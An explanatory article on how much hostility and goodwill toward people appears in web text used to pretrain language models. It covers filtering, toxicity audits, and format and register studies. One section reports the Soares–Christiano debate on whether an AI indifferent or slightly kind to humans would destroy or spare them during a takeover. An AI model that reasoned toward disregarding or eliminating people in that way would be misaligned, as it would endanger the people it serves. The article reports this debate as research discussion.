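# Hostility and goodwill toward humans in web-scale AI training text

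## What pretraining text is and why its attitudes toward people matter

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns from a pretraining corpus, an enormous body of text that people mostly wrote for other purposes. The corpus includes news stories, recipes, patents, forum quarrels, product pages and fan fiction, and most of it usually comes from the public web. Some writers insult or threaten other people, while others answer a stranger's question about a leaking boiler. Researchers have tried to count how much of the text shows hostility and how much shows goodwill, and people who worry about advanced AI want to know whether the balance affects how a model treats human beings.

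Ill will toward people is hard to count because it takes several forms and the usual tools detect only some of them. It is also unclear how much a model's behaviour depends on the amount of ill will in its training text, since many steps separate the web page from the finished chatbot.

### From web page to chatbot

The raw material comes from a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Crawling at web scale is expensive, so many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive that a small American nonprofit of the same name has collected since 2008. The nonprofit says the archive holds more than 300 billion pages. The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages, about a third of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). According to a count that Common Crawl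 quotes, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

The archive is a partial and unrepresentative sample of the web, according to Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), which draws on interviews with the nonprofit's director and its main crawl engineer. The crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, and English dominates. Sites including Facebook and the New York Times block it from most or all of their pages, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). Later filtering cannot recover pages that the crawler never fetched, as Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. Most of what people write to one another on Facebook, kind or cruel, is therefore missing from the archive. The nonprofit deliberately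 leaves hate speech in because some of the archive's users study it.

Developers then discard most of the crawl. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, has published the data and code for its Olmo models, along with an unusually full account of this filtering. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. The team used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and non-English pages, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies (deduplication) cut that to 9.7 billion. The team sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality score, then mixed them with academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. The final mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76.1% of them from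 Common Crawl.

Those web filters are designed to remove spam, clutter and low-quality text, not ill will toward people, so whether hostile text survives is mostly a side effect. Mixing then changes how often the model sees each page. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages never reach the model, while the top 5% appear seven times. If hateful pages mostly scored low, the model would train on far fewer of them than a survey of the pool would suggest, but it would train on more if eloquent contempt scored well.

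In pretraining, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this trillions of times lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the training text.

Predicting text well takes more than a knowledge of grammar. To predict how an argument on a web forum will continue, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and personality traits, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. This is why the attitudes in the text matter. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If it is given the first half of a threat or a letter of condolence, it tends to write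 the rest in kind.

Olmo 3 then went through midtraining, a shorter run on 100 billion more carefully selected tokens. More than half of these tokens came from synthetic documents, which are written by a model for use in training, and most of the synthetic text was mathematics, code and question-answering. The model then trained on long documents before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. In post-training, developers give the model example dialogues to imitate, train it to prefer the better of two answers, and reward it for answers that pass a check. This stage takes much less computation than training the base model, which Ettinger and colleagues put at over 90% of the total.

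### The corpora that outsiders can open

The companies behind the strongest models keep their training text to themselves. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, sorts models into proprietary ones, open-weight ones (anyone can download the model, though often not the data) and the few whose makers release everything. Even for the open-weight Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the documentation describes the training data only coarsely, if at all, as Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) complain in *DataComp-LM*. Several large companies also run crawlers of their own. Audits therefore examine public corpora, and anyone who applies the results to ChatGPT or Claude is assuming that the private text looks much the same. Besides Common Crawl itself, four names come up again and again:

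- C4 is a filtered English corpus that Google made from the April 2019 crawl. It has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, by the count of Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, who also found that the best-represented website in it was Google's patent archive. One of its rules discards any page that contains a word from a public list of "bad words".
- Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, has about 3 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, combined web pages with code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia.
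- FineWeb comes from the company Hugging Face. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, reduced 96 crawls to 36 trillion tokens with basic filters, to 20 trillion by deduplication and to 15 trillion with further filters. It has since passed 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).
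- DCLM is first of all a raw pool, 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents, which takes in everything Common Crawl gathered before 2023. Li and colleagues also distilled a training set of 3.8 trillion tokens from it, less than 2% of the pool.

C4, the oldest of the four, is about a hundredth the size of FineWeb, so a finding about C4 need not carry over.

Developers may not keep filtering this heavily. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models above about 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) eventually performed better when trained on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl than on any of five filtered versions of it. The sample had 670 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a real corpus, so this is at most weak evidence. If the result held at full scale, developers would have a reason to keep more of the raw web, including abusive text.

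### Five things that pass for hostility

Discussions of "toxic" training data tend to run together five things that can occur quite separately. The sentences below are invented.

- Offensive wording: "Best damn concert of my life, you beautiful bastards."
- Hostility toward a person: "I hope Martin loses his job, and I hope his children are there to see it."
- Hatred of a group: "Those islanders are vermin, and no decent town should let them in." The word "vermin" also makes this dehumanizing language, which denies people human standing.
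- A judgement on humanity: "Human beings are the worst thing that ever happened to this planet." Such judgements can be favourable too.
- Indifference to humans: "The reservoir will fill by March, and the survey lists no obstacles," written about a valley where four thousand people live.

Audits usually use a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for rude, abusive or offensive wording. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity has no single agreed definition, and the examples show why a toxicity rate cannot substitute for a rate of hostility to humans. The concertgoer swears but means well, while the person who wishes ruin on Martin uses no rude words. Someone can think humanity a disaster and still be courteous to everyone they meet, and a man who hates the islanders may think highly of mankind because he has only people like himself in mind.

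The indifference in the reservoir sentence lies in what the writer left out, so a classifier that scores the words has nothing to flag. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns this attitude rather than hatred, because a very capable system that did not care about people either way could do them enormous harm while pursuing something else. A corpus could score zero on every measure of hate without reducing that worry.

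Some people who expect AI systems to become very powerful hope that a system trained on human writing would keep at least a little kindness toward humans, much as most humans keep a little for animals, and that a little might be enough. But the same writing is full of cruelty, and a model that picks up kindness from the text could presumably pick up cruelty too. This is largely why people want to know how much of each the text contains.

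### Shares of documents, sentences and tokens

The prevalence of hostility, meaning the share of a corpus that is hostile, depends on whether we count documents, sentences or words. Suppose a web page has a 3,000-word article on growing tomatoes and one comment, two sentences and 20 words long, telling the author to drop dead. If we count documents, the prevalence is 100%, because the only page contains hostility. If we count sentences and the article has 150 of them, it is 2 in 152, or 1.3%. If we count words, it is 20 in 3,020, or just under 0.7%.

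The unit also determines what a filter removes. If the comment contained a word from C4's list, C4's rule would discard the text about tomatoes along with the insult. Dolma's hate classifier scores sentences one at a time, so it would remove at most the offending sentences. Dolma treats each Reddit post and comment as a separate document, so on Reddit the insult would be its own document. Dolma also drops Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters, so the insult would be left out.

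In real corpora, a group of pages can make up different shares of the documents and the tokens. Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without its word list applied. The version without it has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, and the version with it has 365 million and 156 billion, so the list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed, perhaps because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Reddit shows the opposite pattern in Dolma, where it supplies 8.6% of the documents but only 2.9% of the tokens.

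A percentage given without a unit could refer to tokens or documents. Tokens are the more natural unit for thinking about training, since the model makes one prediction per token and the training procedure averages over tokens. Counting by document measures how many pages contain any abuse at all.

People hold roughly three views about hostility in web text. Some think there is enough of it to worry about, because popular filters target pornography and menu text but leave other harmful material in place, as the Mozilla Foundation objects, and because even 1% of a mix the size of Olmo 3's would be 59 billion tokens. Others think most of the text is neutral, helpful or kind, so a model learns from far more examples of ordinary decency than of contempt. Still others think overall proportions matter little, because a base model learns to write as many characters, or personas, and, according to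 Marks and colleagues, post-training draws out and refines one of them.

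## The case that web text carries a worrying amount of hostility

Web corpora are so large that even a small share of hostile text amounts to a lot. In the audit that comes closest to measuring hostility, about 0.3% of FineWeb's pages promoted hatred or violence. FineWeb had 15 trillion tokens at its release, so those pages would hold about 45 billion tokens if they are of average length. That would be more than enough text to train a model like GPT-2, since OpenWebText, a public imitation of the training corpus of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, has 7.8 billion tokens.

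The amount of abuse matters to people who hold this view because they think that filters miss much of it and that models repeat it. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, call even a small fraction of hate-inciting websites worrying, because a model can reproduce such language when a prompt elicits it and cannot judge whether it is appropriate.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested five early models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. It scored their output with Perspective, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. With no prompt, the worst of 100 short passages from each model scored above 0.5 on average. The study also gave the models the openings of real sentences. For 48% of the openings that were harmless in themselves, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation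 in 25 tries. The test was hard because half of the full sentences were toxic, and at least a third of the harmless openings must have come from toxic sentences.

These researchers mainly fear a model that abuses or demeans its users. Counting web pages cannot show whether such a model would also act against people.

### Hate speech in Common Crawl

Luccioni and Viviano took a random 1% of the files in the crawl of November and December 2020. Filtering by language left 5,835,339 pages, which they ran through three hate-speech detectors. The first, a list of hateful words and phrases, flagged the 6.38% of pages that contained three or more entries. HateSonar, a statistical classifier trained on web forums and Twitter, flagged 4.02%. Delimit, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%.

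The three detectors gave similar percentages but reacted to different things. The word list picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also picked up debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of the pages Delimit flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The similar percentages are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if all three detectors had flagged the same pages.

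The audit also tested a popular quality filter. Developers train a small language model on Wikipedia, measure how badly it predicts each web page (the page's perplexity), and drop the pages it predicts worst. Luccioni and Viviano sorted their sample into three equal groups by perplexity. Pages with three or more sexual phrases made up 1.36% of the whole sample but only 0.42% of the best-predicted third. The hate figures changed little. The word list flagged 6.19% of the best-predicted third and HateSonar flagged 3.47%, while the share flagged by Delimit rose to 5.77%. This is presumably because fluent racist essays read more like Wikipedia than pages of pornographic search terms do.

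### What other filters leave behind

OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus, WebText, from about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to, leaving out links from a blocklist of subreddits (Reddit's forums) with sexual or otherwise offensive content. Gehman and colleagues counted documents as toxic if Perspective scored them 0.5 or higher. By that measure, 4.3% of WebText was toxic, about twice the 2.1% they found in OpenWebText. The comparison does not prove that the blocklist was useless, because the two corpora cover different periods, but a good deal of toxic text clearly remained. Reddit users had also shared at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents on r/The_Donald, which Reddit restricted, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

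Perspective has separate scores for insults, attacks on someone's identity and threats, which are closer to hostility than toxicity in general is. In OpenWebText, 3.3% of documents reached 0.5 for insults, 5.5% for identity attacks and 5.5% for threats. The WebText figures were 5.0%, 5.0% and 4.2%. Oddly, high threat scores were more than twice as common in OpenWebText as high toxicity scores. Much of the corpus comes from news sites, and reports of wars and crimes may have raised the threat scores.

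C4's "bad words" rule also left toxic text in the dataset. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined C4 and nine other corpora using a different list of offensive terms and a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. It applied the classifier to each sentence and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one. The word list caught only 0.01% of C4's documents, but the classifier flagged 5.75%. C4 also retained 158,000 uses of possibly offensive terms for minorities, about one per million tokens, but only 47 uses of other offensive terms. The filter had removed almost all ordinary obscenity but left many slurs. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites these counts to support its remark that popular training mixes contain toxic language.

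When the Allen Institute built Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues were surprised to find that the filters for quality and for toxic content removed largely different text. A developer who filters only for quality will therefore keep most of the toxic text. The team also tried two cut-offs for the toxic-content filters. The lenient one, 0.4, removed 5.5–7.3% of the web text, and the strict one, 0.0004, removed 29.1–34.9%. The strict cut-off generally produced better models, but the team chose the lenient one because it needed the tokens.

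Common tools also miss most of the text that a more capable model scores as unsafe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score part of FineWeb from 0 (safe) to 5. On pages set aside for testing, a profanity checker caught 3% of those scored 1 or higher and 9% of those scored 3 or higher. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, caught 10% and 26%. This is a slightly unfair test of both tools, because the scale covers dangers as different as terrorism and bad financial advice.

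Maini and colleagues propose that every corpus should come with a "report card". Theirs plots the distribution of safety scores for a sample of FineWeb and shows how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens. The phrases for hate include "xenophobic remark" and "derogatory comment", which people use far more often to describe or condemn hatred than to express it. The counts for hate are therefore a poor measure of how many writers hate anyone.

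Some developers choose to leave toxic text in their training data. Meta explains in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the open-weight models of that name, that it did no extra filtering because a model that has seen hate speech is better at recognising it. Heavy filtering can also accidentally delete text about some demographic groups, and Meta observed that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples in later safety training. The company ran HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, on a 10% sample of its English text and averaged the line scores in each document. About 0.2% of documents averaged 0.5 or higher, which Meta called a small amount.

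### Pages that promote hatred and pages that discuss it

A page about the history of lynching may use most of the same words as a page calling for a lynching. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to separate pages that discuss a harm from pages that promote it by sorting them into three classes. Safe pages have nothing to do with a harm, topical pages report or discuss it (such as an encyclopedia article on riots), and toxic pages promote it (such as a page that endorses terrorism). The scheme covers five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm such as conspiracy theories and health disinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-harm.

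The Microsoft team wrote detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni and had it label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Toxic pages made up 4.1% of the Common Crawl sample, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb. Most of these pages have little to do with ill will. Sexual content accounts for 2.2 of Common Crawl's 4.1 percentage points, and self-harm, which includes pages that encourage extreme dieting, is the largest category in FineWeb at 1.6%.

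The share of pages labelled toxic for hate and violence was 0.2% in Common Crawl and 0.3% in both C4 and FineWeb. Of all the figures in these audits, these come closest to measuring hostility toward people. On a hand-labelled test set, the labelling model missed about four in ten of the pages that promoted hate or violence, but even doubling the figures would leave them well under 1%. They still support the complaint about filters, because the share of hateful pages is no lower in the two filtered corpora than in the raw crawl. The share of toxic sexual pages, by contrast, fell from 2.2% in the raw crawl to 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb.

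Topical pages on hate and violence were far more common, at 1.2% of Common Crawl, 2.8% of C4 and 3.5% of FineWeb. For every page in FineWeb that promotes hatred or violence, about twelve report on, analyse or criticise it. Filtering seems to raise the share of topical pages because it removes shopping pages and keeps news.

This weakens the argument from size. If 0.3% of FineWeb is 45 billion tokens of hateful text, then 3.5% is 525 billion tokens of reporting and comment on hatred and violence. Since a larger corpus has more of every kind of text, the absolute amount matters in addition to the percentage only if a model needs a certain quantity of hateful text to learn hatred, however much other text it is trained on.

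The category is also narrow, covering the promotion of racial and ethnic hatred, support for terrorism and campaigns of harassment. A spiteful comment below a recipe would probably not make the page count as toxic, and an essay arguing that humanity deserves to die out might not either. The share of pages containing some hostility must therefore be higher than 0.3%.

### Beyond English

These audits mostly cover English text, and the few counts in other languages measure different things. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) covers public-domain text in several languages, including French and Italian books and American newspapers. It used the model Llama 3.1 to rate texts from 0 to 3 on violence and four other dimensions. At most 3% of the texts in any dataset got the highest rating. On most dimensions, fewer than 5% of texts scored above 0. Violence was an exception because the model flagged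 almost any description of a violent event.

*ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) scores every text in a corpus of Chinese web pages for toxicity and reports a score of 0.0 for 97.41% of them. It counts only texts scoring above 0.99 as toxic, so at most 2.59% of the corpus is toxic by its standard.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report much larger numbers in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*. They found that "pollution" ranged from 0.50% to 83.38% across 11 Chinese corpora or Chinese parts of multilingual ones. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, it rose from 35.35% in 2021 to 79.52% in 2026, with a dip in between. But their categories of pollution are pornography, gambling, online games, online video and garbled phrases, with none for hatred.

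The method also inflates the share. The team sampled each corpus, built a vocabulary of its frequent character sequences, and counted only sequences with at least three Chinese characters. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two, so the count leaves out a lot of ordinary prose and picks up advertising phrases that spam sites repeat. The audit is good evidence that Chinese web text needs cleaning and that careful cleaning works, since five of the corpora were below 1%, but it does not measure how hostile the text is.

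### Why the figures differ by a factor of ten or more

| Text | Audit | What the audit counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Luccioni and Viviano | Pages that a hate-speech detector flagged (three detectors) | 4.02%, 5.24%, 6.38% |
| Common Crawl | Mendu and colleagues | Pages that promote any of five harms | 4.1% |
| Common Crawl | Mendu and colleagues | Pages that promote hate or violence | 0.2% |
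| C4 | Elazar and colleagues | Documents with at least one toxic sentence | 5.75% |
| C4 | Elazar and colleagues | Documents with at least one listed term | 0.01% |
| C4 | Mendu and colleagues | Pages that promote any of five harms; hate or violence only | 2.1%; 0.3% |
| FineWeb | Mendu and colleagues | Pages that promote any of five harms; hate or violence only | 3.9%; 0.3% |
| OpenWebText | Gehman and colleagues | Documents with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
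| OpenWebText | Elazar and colleagues | Documents with at least one toxic sentence; one listed term | 16.47%; 13.8% |
| WebText | Gehman and colleagues | Documents with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more | 4.3% |
| BookCorpus (books used to train GPT-1) | Gehman and colleagues | Sentences with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more | 9.1% |
| mC4 (English part), The Pile, OSCAR, RedPajama | Elazar and colleagues | Documents with at least one toxic sentence | 6.09%, 8.27%, 9.58%, 10.3% |
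| peS2o (academic papers) | Elazar and colleagues | Documents with at least one toxic sentence; one listed term | 9.56%; 17.0% |
| Llama 2's English text | *Llama 2* | Documents whose lines average 0.5 or more | about 0.2% |
| Dolma's web text | Soldaini and colleagues | Text removed at a cut-off of 0.4; of 0.0004 | 5.5–7.3%; 29.1–34.9% |
| Public-domain text, several languages | *Toxicity of the Commons* | Texts with the highest toxicity rating | 0–3% |
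| Chinese web pages | *ChineseWebText 2.0* | Texts with any toxicity score above 0.0 | 2.59% |
| 11 Chinese corpora | Zhang and colleagues | Longer character sequences typical of spam or pornography | 0.50–83.38% |

Most of the spread comes from differences in method. Elazar and colleagues applied one classifier to six English corpora made largely from web pages, and the results ranged from 5.75% for C4 to 16.47% for OpenWebText, a difference of less than a factor of three. Results vary more when different methods are applied to the same corpus. OpenWebText is 2.1% toxic by one method and 16.47% by another. For Common Crawl, the highest hate figure is about thirty times the lowest.

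Whether a page counts as toxic depends heavily on how its sentence scores are combined. The tomato article, with its 150 harmless sentences and two-sentence insult, is toxic under the rule that Elazar and colleagues used, because one bad sentence is enough. Under Meta's rule, if each sentence is a line and the two insulting ones score 1 while the rest score 0, the page averages 0.013 and passes easily. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes a compromise, which is to cut documents into 2,000-token pieces and score each piece.

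The one-sentence rule also makes long documents more likely to count as toxic. Suppose the classifier flags one sentence in a thousand in any text, rightly or wrongly. The median C4 document has 227 tokens, or about 11 sentences, and would have a 1% chance of counting as toxic. The median peS2o paper has 4,582 tokens, or about 229 sentences, and would have a 20% chance. This may partly explain why academic papers look as toxic as the web.

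The choice of cut-off can have just as large an effect. In Luccioni and Viviano's sample, 17.78% of pages contained at least one phrase from the hate list, 6.38% contained three or more, and 1.16% contained ten or more. They chose three as the cut-off because word lists wrongly flag many pages, but the data don't show that hate speech begins at three phrases.

Finally, the audits measure different things. Perspective responds to rudeness, while Mendu and colleagues classify pages by whether they promote a harm, which is why their figure for hate and violence is so much lower than the others. The best available estimate of the share of web pages intended to make people hate or hurt others is 0.2–0.3%. The figures of 5–16% for English web text are closer to the share of pages with at least one nasty-looking sentence, and they include an unknown number of jokes, quotations and false alarms.

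## The case that most web text is neutral, helpful or kind

If about 0.3% of web pages promote hatred or violence, nearly all pages have some other purpose. Most people who write for strangers want to sell them something, tell them some news or show them how to fix a tap, and insulting the reader makes that harder. On this view, a model that learns to predict such writing should tend toward goodwill, because it mostly imitates people who were trying to be useful.

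If a model must simulate the writers it predicts, it presumably gets far more practice at working out which advice would help a stranger than at composing threats. Most of the cruelty in its training text also appears in observers' descriptions, since pages that discuss hatred far outnumber pages that promote it.

A more modest version of the view is only that most web text is neutral. This is easier to defend, but it does little to reassure people who worry more about indifference toward humans than about hatred of them.

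### Would a little kindness be enough?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, disputes the hope that a little kindness in an AI would be enough to protect people. In his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI indifferent to people would destroy them, because it could burn living things for energy and would have a reason to stop people from building a rival. Soares allows that an AI that cared about humans would spare them, much as some horses survived the arrival of cars because people liked having them around. But nobody knows how to make an AI care in that way, and he thinks making it care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right goals in full.

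Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Soares had passed over the main question. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so even a very slight wish for people to survive could be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment. Preferences form in messy ways, so an AI might well end up with some small concern for the civilisation that built it. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He thought the most likely causes were wars between AI systems and killings during the takeover.

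Christiano did not mention training text in his comment, but in a later discussion with Soares he noted that language models learn by closely imitating humans, who are known to be kind.

In the original exchange, Soares agreed that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he doubted that this would save anyone. People who preserve a wilderness might also remake it so that wild animals stop suffering. An AI slightly fond of people might likewise replace them with an improved imitation, which Soares does not count as survival. Another problem with the argument from training text is that a model could learn to write like a kind person without being kind.

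Christiano notes that a tiny wish for people to die would outweigh the resources just as easily as a tiny wish for them to live, and he mentions that AI systems "may just not like humans very much". Web text could supply traces of both wishes, so the share of kind text would matter to this argument only if it affected which trace survived training or which was stronger. Neither Christiano nor Soares argues that it does.

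### How much of the web is there to help

Several research groups have sorted web pages by type, which gives a rough idea of how much text people wrote to help or inform. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) divided 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats, such as tutorials and product pages. They had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the rest.

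The table gives the share of tokens in ten of the formats, in the whole corpus and after each of two popular quality filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter keeps pages that score well for educational value. The DCLM filter keeps pages that resemble a set of reference texts, mostly conversations with GPT-4.

| Format | Whole corpus | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
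| Tutorials (recipes, do-it-yourself guides, courses) | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge articles (encyclopedias, neutral reference text) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Technical documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
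| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

The first six formats, which exist to explain things or solve problems, make up only 9.8% of the corpus, less than product pages alone. Adding news articles, academic papers and professional nonfiction brings the total to 28.1%. The total passes half only if we also count personal blogs, which bring it to 51.0%. But Wettig and colleagues define a personal blog as an individual's writing, typically about their experiences and opinions. That could be a widow's advice on grief or a rant about the neighbours, so the claim that most web text is helpful depends on the format whose contents we know least about.

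Filtering strengthens the case. The six explanatory formats rise to 25.8% of the text after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 17.4% after the DCLM filter. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of formats that would do best on two common benchmarks, they arrived at one with 20.3% tutorials and almost no spam. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train on more instructional text, whether or not they care about kindness. However, the DCLM filter also raises the share of comment sections, where people do much of their arguing, by half.

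These shares are approximate. The small classifier agreed with the large model on about 92% of the pages whose format the large model was confident about, and on 80.5% in the format where they agreed least. Classification errors distort the shares of rare formats most. If the classifier had mistaken 2% of blog text for question-and-answer forums, that would account for more than half of the forums' 0.8%. Each page also has only one label, so a patient answer in a discussion thread counts as part of a comment section, and a fight below a recipe counts as part of a tutorial.

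### Sorting by register

Linguists sort text by register, meaning the kind of language people use in a particular situation, such as a recipe, a sermon or a sales pitch. A group at the University of Turku in Finland has trained a classifier to recognise registers on the web. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) applied it to HPLT v2, a corpus made from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The English documents divide as follows:

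| Register | Typical text | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 27.1% |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 6.5% |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 5.4% |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 3.3% |
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 1.8% |
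| Lyrical or spoken | Song lyrics, poems, interviews | 0.7% |
| More than one register | | 23.6% |
| None | | 2.5% |

Descriptive text is the largest group, which fits the claim that much of the web exists to inform. Instructions are rare, although some how-to pages must be among the 23.6% with more than one label. The classifier is also less accurate than the one for formats, with an F1 score of 77% on the five languages it was trained on. F1 combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

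How-to text has a slightly larger share when measured in tokens. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) lists about 100 billion tokens of it in a less heavily cleaned version of the same English corpus. That is roughly 3.5% of the tokens listed for the nine main registers, close to the 3.6% that Wettig's team found for tutorials. Commercial text has about 421 billion tokens and opinion 416 billion. Machine-translated pages have 306 billion, about three times as many as how-to text.

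The Turku team then trained a small model on each register and tested the models on standard benchmarks. Descriptions and instructions were among the most useful training text, and opinion did surprisingly well. Models trained on the best combinations of these registers beat one trained on FineWeb, while adding forum discussions and transcripts of speech lowered the scores. A developer who chose text this way would have more explanation and less conversation in the training data. That would remove many insults, but also many exchanges in which people help each other.

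The proportions vary with the language and how researchers collect pages. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a later version of the corpus, 33% of English documents describe a thing or a person, while half of the Esperanto documents are encyclopedia articles. In the hand-labelled collections in *Beyond the English Web* (2021), commercial persuasion is one of the four most common registers in Finnish, French and Swedish but relatively infrequent in English.

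### Pleasant words

Vocabulary provides a second line of evidence. In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that human communication leans positive everywhere. Early tests on isolated words gave conflicting results. In *Positivity of the English language* (2011), Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues collected human ratings of more than 10,000 of the most frequent English words, drawn from four large bodies of text, and found that the words clearly leaned positive.

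Dodds, Clark and Desu (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, extended the method to ten languages. People rated 100,000 words from 24 collections of text, and the words leaned positive in every language. Words and their translations also received similar ratings. The positive lean hardly depended on how often people used a word, so a few very common cheerful words cannot explain it.

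This is good evidence about vocabulary, but pleasant words are not the same as goodwill. Consider two invented sentences:

- "Discover a fresh, beautiful smile at our sunny new clinic!"
- "I'm so sorry your father died, and I can drive you to the funeral."

A count of pleasant words would rate the dental clinic's text higher, but only the second writer shows any care for the reader. Advertising is full of words like "love", "enjoy" and "free", and product pages make up more than a tenth of the web text that Wettig's team sorted. Cruel text can contain pleasant words too, as in "I'd love to see them beg."

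Researchers studying how people treat one another therefore have to separate that treatment from good and bad news. *Social Priors* (2026) does this with synthetic documents. Some describe worlds in which people treat one another well or badly. Two other sets are equally positive or negative but leave out dealings between people. One describes good fortune, and the other misfortune caused by chance, nature or circumstance. If a model trained on the cruel world behaves differently from one trained on misfortune, negative text alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The study of word ratings has no such control, so its result could come from pleasant subjects as easily as from friendly writers.

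### From helpful to friendly

A boiler repair manual is very helpful to its readers. It includes, for example, a warning to turn off the gas before removing the front panel. The writer may have included that warning out of concern for the reader's safety or because the company's lawyers worried about a lawsuit, and the wording would be the same in either case. A model could learn to produce excellent manuals from such text without learning any attitude toward the people who use them.

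People who take the optimistic view could reply that writers' attitudes matter less than the patterns in their text. Across millions of manuals and forum answers, a solution follows a question or problem. A model that learned this pattern would tend to help people, which would satisfy most users. I think this is the better version of the argument because it doesn't require guessing what the writers felt. But this pattern serves the reader, who may want help against someone else. A guide to evicting tenants helps landlords, and instructions for stalking a former partner would still have the format of a tutorial.

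It is therefore worth separating three kinds of text that the claim "most of the web is neutral, helpful or kind" runs together:

- Text that expresses care for people, such as "Take all the time you need, and we'll look after the shop."
- Text written for the reader's benefit that expresses no such care, such as "Turn off the gas before removing the panel."
- Text with no stance toward people that does not particularly set out to help them, such as "Showing 1–24 of 310 items. Sort by price."

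Researchers have measured only the second kind, and only roughly. The 9.8% of tokens in explanatory formats is a reasonable low estimate. The 51.0% that includes news and blogs is a very generous estimate, because many of those pages express opinions or feelings of every sort.

Nobody has directly counted the text that takes no stance toward people. It includes many lists, legal notices and spam pages, and some text that hardly has an author. Speakers of 22 languages who read random samples of HPLT v2 judged about 10% of the documents unnatural on average. But a format label can't establish that a page has no stance, since even a product description can contain contempt for people who buy the cheaper model.

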